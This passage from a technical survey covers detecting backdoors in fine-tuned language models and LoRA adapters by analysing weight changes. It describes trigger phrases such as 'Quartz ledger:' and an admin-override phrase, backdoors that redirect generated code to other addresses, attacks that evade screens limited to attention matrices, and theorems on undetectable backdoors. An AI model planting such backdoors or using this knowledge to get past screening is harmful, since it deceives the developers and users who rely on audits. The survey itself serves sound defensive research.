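5. Convert the raw score to $z(k) = (r(k) - \mu(k))/s(k)$.
6. Take each token's highest $z$ over all the modules, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

This is related to the SVD but does not pick out the top directions. In terms of the singular values and input directions of $D$,

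$$\|D\,x\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

so every direction counts, including weak ones that a top-20 cut-off would discard. A trigger that spreads over many small directions can still add up to a high score.

Comparing with clean models is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 12, and clean pairs average 11.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its $z$ is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, and clean pairs average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its $z$ is 10. The adjustment therefore ranks "ledger" above "the" despite its lower raw score. In a test on three backdoors, the adjusted score identified the trigger every time, and the raw score never did.

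The backdoors made models agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a country's capital city when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired correct answers with decoys that shared part of the phrase, such as "Safety ledger:". A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could therefore return a decoy.

A token from the trigger phrase ranked first in all 14 of the ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, ranking "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens would count as correct. Khilar wrote down the scoring rule before creating the trigger phrases for these tests, which reduces the risk that the method was tuned to them. However, Khilar had already used the GPT-2-medium phrases to help choose which layers to scan.

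The same score can help decide whether a model has a backdoor, but its reliability depends on how the clean models were trained. When Khilar tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two exceeded the threshold. After every weight change was rescaled to a typical size, none of six clean models exceeded it, and the backdoored models in that test still did.

A high score doesn't show which weights cause the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, Khilar found the trigger at the top of the list although the backdoor no longer worked. The scanned weights contain a trace of the trigger, but the model doesn't need it to misbehave. An investigator can use the trace to choose phrases to test, but can't remove the backdoor by resetting those weights.

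All the tested models had fewer than about 500 million parameters and learned one artificial task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The filter in the last step would miss a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words.

### Giving a language model a summary of the change

A person or a model still has to judge whether the words in ΔW are suspicious. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave this job to a language model, GPT-6 Astra. The suspect models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small model, that Bulut had fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of one ending in ".test".

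A script summarised each weight change on one page with two tables. The first listed the tokens that best matched the top 16 output directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with the neurons that had changed most. For the second, the script fed each of 115 tokens from example answers to the last MLP of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, then listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. For a backdoored model, one row might show that "test" now raises "invalid", and that this happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

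Bulut added the second table because the top directions left out most of the change. In three models used during development, the top 16 directions of the MLP's output matrix held 15% to 19% of the squared change in the median layer, compared with the 2.5% they would hold if all 640 directions were equally strong. The top directions showed both the old ending and the new one in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models.

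GPT-6 Astra read the page, some example tasks, and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. On a site with 10,000 fine-tuned models, ten of them backdoored, those rates would produce about 220 false alarms and eight or nine real finds.

Bulut tested what these verdicts depended on by altering the page and the brief. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when the rows about "invalid" were removed, compared with 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. When Bulut stated in the brief that the change of address was intended, it flagged one. A brief can therefore help distinguish intended changes from hidden ones, a problem that Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls do not solve.

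Another control used clean models whose training answers contained ".invalid" as often as the backdoored models' did, but only when the task asked for it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 5 of 640. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ".invalid" hardly ever appeared on these models' pages. The base model could already write such addresses on request, so the fine-tuning had little to change.

Detection fell as the poison became rarer, from 15 of 16 models at a poisoning rate of 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. It also depended on the kind of backdoor:

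| Hidden change to the code | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Address ending in ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |

Bulut designed the page with the ".invalid" backdoor in mind, and it worked best on similar backdoors. In a small check on the larger Gemma 3 1B, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine models with the ".invalid" backdoor and none of the 27 clean models.

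Most of the method's success seems to come from the steps before the language model reads anything. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of tests, Bulut found no statistically significant difference between the script and GPT-6 Astra. The language model's ability still mattered, since a smaller open-weight model flagged nothing.

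Running the models worked better than examining their weights. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks with their answers, without any trigger, and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model gave a higher probability than the base model did. GPT-6 Astra then judged this list instead of the page about the weights.

| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
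|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference between 40 and 46 for full fine-tuning could be chance (p = 0.07), but the difference for adapters could not. Comparing outputs worked because these backdoors made "invalid" slightly more likely even without the trigger. Bulut did not test backdoors that affect outputs less when the trigger is absent, like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, for which comparing outputs worked much less well.

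The method failed on adapters even though an adapter's change has so few directions that the summary could include all of them. These adapters changed only the attention modules, so the last MLP was unchanged and the more informative table was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, all from the set-up that changed the attention's output matrix directly, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of those seven. The result shows that capturing every direction of a change is not enough if the hidden behaviour doesn't translate into recognisable words. It doesn't show that adapters are unreadable, since Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor detected most LoRA backdoors. Classifiers trained on labelled adapters avoid the difficulty by using the singular values instead of words.

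## Classifying LoRA adapters from their singular values

Several groups have tried to classify adapters from their weights alone, so that a site hosting thousands of them could check each new one on upload. They train a classifier on a few numbers that summarise the singular values of each adapter in a set known to be clean or backdoored.

These numbers take little computation, because nobody has to build the full weight change. A standard method rewrites each of the adapter's two thin matrices as a matrix $Q$, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, times a small square matrix $R$:

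$$B = Q_BR_B,\qquad A^\top = Q_AR_A,\qquad BA = Q_B\,(R_BR_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top.$$

Multiplying by the $Q$s doesn't change the non-zero singular values, so it is enough to decompose the small matrix in the middle.

### Four features of a spectrum

Suppose the change to one weight matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$. Four features are common:

- **Largest singular value**, $\sigma_1$.
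- **Energy share**, $\sigma_1^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, the part of the squared size that lies in the strongest direction.
- **Stable rank**, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, roughly the number of directions that carry the change.
- **Spectral entropy**, $H = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ with $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, which is 0 for a single direction and $\log r$ when all $r$ are equally strong.

The two changes in the table have almost the same overall size. Their Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) are 3.46 and 3.40.

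| Feature | Singular values 3, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 3 | 1.7 |
| Energy share | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Stable rank | 1.33 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.24 | 1.39 |

Stable rank is the reciprocal of the energy share, so the two carry the same information. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute the share from the singular values rather than their squares, which gives 0.5 and 0.25 here.

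They expected a backdoor to look more like the left-hand column, because a rule such as "if the trigger appears, output this" is simple and a few strong directions might be enough to store it.

### A detector that made no errors

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They used only the four attention weight matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21. For each matrix, they computed the largest singular value, its share, the entropy, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis, which is high when a few individual weights changed far more than the rest. This gives 20 numbers per adapter.

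Each base model had its own logistic regression, which adds up the 20 numbers with learned weights and turns the total into a probability. The calibration set had 400 clean adapters, trained on eight public datasets, and 100 backdoored ones. The backdoors used either the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as a trigger, at poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The test set had 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. Test accuracy was 100% for all three base models.

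They compare other ranks and layers using a separability score, and don't report this detector's test accuracy for them. To compute the score, they rescale four measures, including a simple classifier's accuracy, so that the worst setting tried gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average them. The score therefore can't be read as a percentage accuracy. At rank 16 it was 0.27 in layer 3, 0.07 in layer 9, 0.79 in layer 21 and 0.74 in layer 27. In layer 21 it was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32, so the choice of layer mattered more than the rank.

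No single feature explains the result. The table gives the AUC of each feature on its own, averaged over the four matrices.

| Feature | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

These figures are slightly inflated, because they count a feature as useful whether backdoored adapters score higher or lower on it. Kurtosis, by far the best feature on Llama, depends on the individual weights and not only on the singular values, so part of the detector's success doesn't come from the spectrum.

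The classifier also caught adapters that someone reading lists of their top tokens would miss. When the team converted the top direction of Llama's output matrix into tokens, a form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average at a poisoning rate of 5%, but was almost always missing from the top 20 at 1%. This fits Bulut's failure to find backdoored adapters from a page of words.

A perfect score on 50 clean adapters doesn't rule out a substantial false positive rate. A detector that flags nearly 6% of clean adapters would still flag none of the 50 about one time in 20, and on a site with 10,000 clean adapters it would raise almost 600 false alarms. The test adapters also shared their triggers and datasets with the calibration set, so the test measures how well the detector recognises new adapters with attacks it was calibrated on.

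### Unfamiliar attacks

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on a public library of backdoored adapters, using Llama 2 7B and four attacks on a news classifier. The attacks' triggers included an inserted sentence, a grammatical structure and a writing style. When trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth, the detector had an average AUC of 0.47, no better than guessing.

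Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detector did almost as badly on attacks it had trained on, with AUCs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the four. Pitzalis and colleagues ran a version that reduces each adapter to five numbers instead of 20, and their library contains only query and value matrices, so their result doesn't directly test the 20-number detector. But it is a good reason not to expect 100% on other people's adapters.

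Their own detector keeps much more detail. *Z-PEFT* computes 16 spectral numbers for each of the parallel heads in every layer's attention module. It does this for the query change, the value change and their sum, which makes about 49,000 numbers for Llama 2 7B. The classifier is still a logistic regression. With one attack left out of training, its average AUC was 0.94. *PEFTGuard* (2024), an earlier detector that feeds the raw weights to a neural network, averaged 0.84 when Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours.

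How well *Z-PEFT* did depended heavily on what they left out:

| Left out of training | AUC on what they left out |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the individual test adapters | 1.00 |
| One rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.96–1.00 |
| One of the four news attacks | 0.91–0.99 |
| An attack on a general assistant | 0.64 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant that redistributes rank between matrices during training | 0.26 |

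*PEFTGuard* classified 98% to 100% of adapters correctly when trained on the same kind of attack. But the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it detected none of the adapters made with CBA, a newer attack that adds a backdoor to an existing adapter without needing its training data.

### Telling training objectives apart

The AUC of 0.26 for AdaLoRA is well below chance. A more extreme case comes from Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, which investigates whether weights reveal an adapter's training objective. Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

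- Ten healthy ones learned to imitate good answers.
- Eight learned to prefer harmful answers to harmless ones, and six learned to prefer unhelpful answers to helpful ones. Both groups used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers.
- Ten involved no training. Paul found a direction in the model's activations that shifts its behaviour and wrote it straight into the adapter's matrices, a form of steering.
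- Four came from an earlier pilot.

A logistic regression trained on 23 adapters separated healthy adapters from the others with an AUC of 1.00 on 11 test adapters. The AUC was also 1.00 in all six comparisons between pairs of groups.

Eleven test adapters are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. A classifier that is right 76% of the time would get all 11 right about one time in 20. The comparison of harmful with unhelpful training had five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would rank them perfectly one time in ten.

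The design also made the main task easier than real screening. All the healthy adapters were trained by imitation rather than DPO, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising the training method. Comparing harmful with unhelpful training avoids this problem, since both used DPO. But those adapters also shared a random seed and differed mainly in the type of preference and the number of training steps, so the test adapters were closely related to those in the training set.

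Paul then trained a classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and applied it to the steered ones. The AUC was 0.00, which means the classifier ranked every pair in the wrong order. A classifier that had learned nothing relevant would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.00 requires a consistent signal. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 1.00, but a site's operators can't tell which uploads need the reversal.

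This can easily happen. Suppose healthy adapters have a stable rank of about 2 and DPO adapters about 3, so the classifier learns that a higher stable rank is worse. Steering adds essentially one direction to each matrix, so a steered adapter has a stable rank near 1 and the classifier rates it as healthier than the healthy adapters. Paul similarly explains that DPO builds up changes in many directions while steering adds one. However, Paul describes the steered adapters as scoring below the DPO ones, so it is unclear how they compared with the healthy ones.

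The steered adapters also made the model repeat tokens instead of writing sentences. No attacker would bother to publish adapters this damaged, and the damage may have caused the reversal. It is less likely to be the full explanation, because the ranking was also largely reversed for AdaLoRA adapters produced by ordinary training.

Paul also tested how the adapters responded to 330 harmful requests. Adapters trained towards harmful answers complied with 27% of them on average, compared with 15% for those trained towards unhelpful answers and 11% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. But nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, and a score that only ranked the 14 DPO adapters above the ten healthy ones could reach a correlation of about 0.85, so the result does not show that the score measures how harmful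 an adapter is.

The directions of the top singular vectors were more useful to Paul's classifier than the singular values. It gave about ten times as much weight to how those directions compared with an average healthy adapter's as to features of the singular values, such as stable rank and entropy.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found a smaller advantage for directions in adapters for image generators. They aimed to identify, without generating any images, adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. They worked only with harmless stand-ins, 957 adapters trained on subjects such as birds, textures and synthetic faces of different ages. Identifying the subject from each matrix's top output direction gave an AUC of 0.979. Singular values did less well, which makes sense because they measure only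 the strength of a change. The eight largest gave 0.959, and the Frobenius norm gave 0.850.

### When the seed matters more than the poison

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model. When the training data included 25 poisoned examples, putting "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of an injection made the adapter label it harmless.

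Lelle's best weight statistic is about size, not the shape of the spectrum. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, it takes

$$\frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's dimensions. This is the typical change to a single weight, and computing it doesn't require an SVD. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B it separated four clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones perfectly. Measures of how far the largest singular values dominate were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, although the average entropy of the MLP matrices reached 0.92. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with norms among their weakest features.

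The table gives the statistic in units of 10⁻⁵. The last column applies the threshold of 10.52, from Qwen 1.5B at rank 16, to every group.

| Base model and rank | Clean | Poisoned | AUC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.00 | None of 6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.00 | All 30 poisoned, no clean |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.00 | All 6, including 3 clean |
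| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.65 | None of 23 |

Changing the rank shifts all the scores, which a new threshold can fix, but no threshold works at 7 billion parameters. Poisoning raised the average score by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that standard deviation on the larger one. All the 7B adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and all those with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, however many poisoned examples they had. A heavily poisoned adapter with seed 1 could therefore look cleaner than a clean one with seed 42. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC of 0.70.

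Lelle attributes this variation to the random starting weights. But the same seed also determined the order of the training data and which examples were poisoned, so the experiment can't fully separate these causes.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the 196 numbers, which had worked on the small Qwen model, scored 0.56, while their average scored 1.00. The perfect score is weak evidence because the test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A random number would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so one or two perfect scores among the 19 statistics tried would not be surprising.

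A behavioural test transferred better. Lelle put phrases other than the trigger (20 for the Qwen models, 40 for Llama) in front of known injections and recorded how often each phrase made the adapter label the injections harmless. The score is the highest rate minus the average rate. With the threshold from Qwen 1.5B, the test flagged all nine poisoned adapters that Lelle tried on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B, and neither of the two clean ones.

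But some of the phrases cited other RFC documents, and such citations also set off the backdoor on Qwen. When the set contained no phrase similar to the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029. Even with similar phrases included, that clean adapter scored 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025.

### Rules for calibrating a screen

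A site should calibrate its screen separately for each base model, rank and training method. Calibrating by rank matters as much for entropy as for Lelle's norms, because the maximum entropy rises from 2.08 at rank 8 to 2.77 at rank 16. The rank is easy to read from the shape of the adapter's matrices, but the training method is harder to establish. Africa and colleagues found that only 21% of 63,288 image adapters from one large platform came with a detailed record of the training settings, and an uploader can falsify that record.

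One remedy is to vary the settings when making the calibration adapters. Africa and colleagues chose each adapter's rank, learning rate and optimizer at random. Their features then revealed an adapter's subject but not its settings, as a screen requires. Without this variation, a screen can flag clean models because of their settings, as happened with Khilar's false positives on clean models trained at a lower learning rate. Random-matrix theory cannot replace clean examples. *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (2026) derives limits on false positives for matrices of realistic size, but warns that trained adapters may not behave like random matrices and that a screen needs a baseline from real adapters.

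The screen should cover every matrix that an adapter changes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Pitzalis and colleagues, and Paul all used only attention matrices. The survey describes an attack called LoRATK that could evade such a screen. The attacker trains one backdoored adapter that changes only the MLPs, then merges it into popular adapters without further training, so the merged adapters' attention matrices would contain no trace of the backdoor. Lelle's backdoor also depended mainly on the MLPs. Replacing the outputs of one type of MLP matrix in four neighbouring layers with those from a clean adapter cut attack success from 73% to 3%, while doing the same for the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%.

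Tests should hold out whole attacks and training methods, not just individual seeds. The TrojAI detectors often failed on kinds of model that were missing from their training sets. Tests should also report each result separately, because an average can hide a training method on which the detector fails, and an attacker could choose that method. For example, AUCs of 0.99 on four training methods and 0.26 on a fifth average 0.84.

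Finally, developers should measure false positives on adapters that other people have made. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of four clean scores, so a fifth clean adapter from the same source has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. Africa and colleagues had no confident false flags on 627 harmless adapters unrelated to age, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.5%. But they trained those adapters themselves, on one concept each, and public adapters are more varied. In their survey, 47% of the adapters had rank 16, 18% had rank 4 and 15% had rank 32, and only 13% changed the attention modules alone. To show that the false positive rate on public adapters is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless ones without a false alarm. Even then, a site with 10,000 harmless adapters could expect up to ten false alarms.

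## What changes when the model is a frontier model

Detectors that analyze weights have tended to do worse as models grow, and a shortage of computing power does not explain the decline. TrojAI's results were worse on large, complex models, and the AUC of Lelle's best statistic fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

### Computing cost

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, and the MLP in each contains three matrices of 8,192 × 28,672 numbers. A full SVD of one of them takes a small constant times

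$$28{,}672 \times 8{,}192^2 \approx 1.9\times10^{12}$$

multiplications. If the constant is ten, all 240 matrices take about 4.6 × 10¹⁵. The model uses about 70 billion multiplications for every token it reads, so the whole job is comparable to having it read 66,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. An SVD uses a processor less efficiently than a language model does, so it would take longer than that suggests, but it is still a trivial expense for a developer. Finding only the top 20 directions takes about 400 times fewer multiplications per pass over the matrix, and a few passes are usually enough.

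Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Splitting the original matrix into sixteen pieces of 8,192 × 1,792 reduces the number of multiplications to about a fifth.

False positives are harder to control in a mixture-of-experts model. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor keeps 20 directions for each MLP and 20 for each attention module. If each expert counts as an MLP, a 32-layer model with 128 experts per layer would have 82,560 directions instead of 1,280. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of 1% would then take 16.5 million harmless inputs instead of 256,000. Their tests, like those of Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues, used models without experts, so it isn't known whether a backdoor would be concentrated in a few experts or spread over many.

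Compressed weights are a bigger obstacle. Developers usually release models in bf16, a format that keeps eight significant bits of each weight. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, and a smaller change can be lost to rounding. A simple 4-bit format with 16 values spread evenly from −0.06 to 0.06 has steps of 0.008, about 65 times coarser. Real 4-bit formats reduce this error by scaling each small block of weights separately, but ΔW computed from 4-bit copies of two models may still be mostly rounding noise.

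Rounding already matters in bf16. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured 13 pairs of released models. In most pairs, more than 90% of the singular values of the weight change were larger than anything rounding could produce. For the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, only 3% were, and 52% of the weights were unchanged. An investigator should therefore compare the models before compression. LoRA adapters mostly avoid the problem, since people usually distribute them separately from the compressed base model.

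### Who can run which test

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that most backdoor defences assume too much access. An auditor of an open-weight model usually has no training data and can't be sure that any related model is clean. Even an employee of the developer may find that the attacker has deleted the poisoned examples.

| Who | What they usually have | Spectral methods they can use |
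|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Training data, weights and checkpoints from each stage | All of them |
| Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | Its own fine-tuning data and both sets of weights | Data screening and tests on ΔW |
| Site hosting models | Uploaded weights or adapters, and the base model if it is public | Tests on weights, ΔW and adapters |
| Customer of a closed model | Inputs and outputs | Image-frequency tests |
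| Outside auditor of a closed model | Whatever the developer grants | Often only image-frequency tests |

Image-frequency tests are the least affected by losing access to a model's internals, but they can take many calls to the model. A heat map of the central 63 × 63 frequencies with 1,000 pictures takes about two million.

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service can also screen the fine-tuning data, but only with representations from another model, which hasn't learned the trigger.

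### Finding something clean to compare with

Developers of open-weight models sometimes release only the finished assistant, and a published base model may not be the one the assistant was fine-tuned from. Altaf found that the released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main version of its supposed base. The closest match, at 0.995, was a checkpoint on a separate branch.

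The mistake would have been easy to miss from the spectrum. As a share of the maximum, the stable rank was 0.077 for the difference between the two unrelated models and 0.080 for the real weight change, while a random matrix of the same shape would have 0.336. Checking the cosine similarity first would have caught the error with almost no computation.

Several methods also need clean fine-tunes of the same base model, as a baseline for how harmless training changes it. Khilar reports that five are enough and that they need not be trained on the same task as the suspect model. Training them takes little compute when the models have a few hundred million parameters. Altaf trained all the comparison models on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

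Researchers can train matched clean controls for models with 70 billion parameters if the fine-tuning is short. Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matched clean control for every configuration. But a frontier model's post-training can involve far more data and many stages, and the developer may complete the full process only once. Brief clean fine-tunes would be a poor substitute, since even a different learning rate made Khilar's detector flag clean models. Earlier versions from the same developer are closer matches, but they may share the poisoned data.

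### What reinforcement learning does to the weight change

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms its answer is right. The resulting weight change appears simpler than the one from supervised fine-tuning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the top singular direction of each weight matrix's change in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. This preserved about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. Changes from supervised fine-tuning needed many more directions.

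The experiment doesn't mean that the change has rank one, because the researchers also scaled the direction up to the size of the whole change:

$$\widehat{\Delta W} = \|\Delta W\|_F\,u_1v_1^\top.$$

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's weights. They found that nearly all the squared size of each change lies in the long tail of weaker directions. They then replaced each change with its top direction alone, enlarged to the size of the full change. If the top direction holds 4% of the squared size, this makes it five times stronger than it was in the trained model. After the replacement, all four models trained only with RLVR lost about four points on a safety benchmark.

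Ye and colleagues conclude that the tail helps preserve safety and general knowledge. Enlarging the top direction may have caused some of the damage, and deleting the tail without rescaling would separate that effect from the effect of losing the tail. But if the tail affects safety, a method that examines only the top few directions could miss a behaviour hidden in the tail.

In other measurements, the change is sparse but nearly full-rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that typically 70% or more of the weights don't change. Rounding could produce much of this pattern, since it erases small changes and scatters noise over many directions. When Altaf first trained models with their weights stored in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights didn't change, even though this was ordinary fine-tuning.

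Longer training seems to spread the change across more weights. In *PRISM* (2026), the share of weights that had changed by more than 1% grew from about 1.5% after 20 steps of reinforcement learning to 5–6% after 960. The overall size of the change grew mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps.

The change also falls outside the places where an investigator without the earlier checkpoint would look. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to leave alone the weights that matter most in a model's own top singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. For one DeepSeek model, *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) found that the change's own leading directions captured 63.8% of its squared size, while the same number of leading directions from the original weights captured 7.0%.

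Even an investigator who has the base model may see little of what reinforcement learning changed. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. Subtracting the base model from the finished model therefore gives almost exactly the change from supervised fine-tuning. To examine the later stages, an investigator needs a checkpoint from just before each one.

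The shape of the spectrum is also a poor guide to what a model learned. Altaf trained one model on pairs of answers with their real preference labels and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped at random, which left no overall preference to learn. The two models' stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055. Training on text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated change.

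A model's behavior can also change greatly while its spectrum barely changes. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that fine-tuning barely moves the singular values of a model's attention matrices and mostly rotates the singular vectors. Altaf added a random change to Qwen3-0.6B's weights, as large as the change from post-training. The random change altered a common summary of the singular values by only 0.5%, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to about 5%.

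### What the undetectability theorems prove

Some backdoors provably evade every practical detector, spectral or not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly by a given procedure. The paper proves two kinds of result, which differ in what the auditor can see.

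In the black-box case, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker can then backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. In a bank's loan model, for example, the signature might sit in the last few digits of the requested amount. Anyone with the secret key can get a loan approved, and nobody else can find an input that the backdoor affects. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read the weights.

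In the white-box case, the auditor sees the weights and even the training data. Here the proofs cover only simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains honestly on the prescribed data but chooses the supposedly random numbers to contain a secret. For one type of network, finding the secret is as hard as a problem called sparse PCA. The auditor receives vectors of length $d$ and must decide whether their covariance is

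$$I \quad\text{or}\quad I + \theta vv^\top,$$

where $v$ is an unknown direction with only $k$ non-zero entries. If θ is large, the top singular vector of the data reveals $v$. If θ is small enough, it doesn't, much as a weak planted piece disappears in a random matrix. An unlimited computer could try every possible set of non-zero entries, but for $d$ = 4,096 and $k$ = 64 there are about 10¹⁴² of them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the spectral methods of Tran and colleagues and of Hayase and colleagues must fail on their constructions unless they can also solve such problems.

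Later work uses more realistic networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, by adding a weak sparse pattern to some layers and covering it with random noise. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Distinguishing a backdoored model from a copy with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA.

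Having the original weights wouldn't solve this problem, because subtracting them leaves the added noise whether or not it contains the pattern. The subtraction would still reveal that someone had added noise, and a cautious site could reject the model for that alone.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a model can have a backdoor that leaves almost no evidence in its weights, even for a detector with unlimited computing power. This is because the backdoored and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution. But the proof requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink their inputs. The backdoor lets its owner make two different inputs produce nearly the same output, rather than switch on a chosen behaviour.

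*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a cryptographic tool for scrambling programs to make backdoors in language models undetectable even with white-box access. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this tool is far from practical, and that models without backdoors must contain scrambled programs too. No frontier model is known to be built this way.

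### Why poisoned data may be different

These attackers all choose weights or random numbers directly, whereas someone who plants documents on the web must rely on the developer's training to create the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces.

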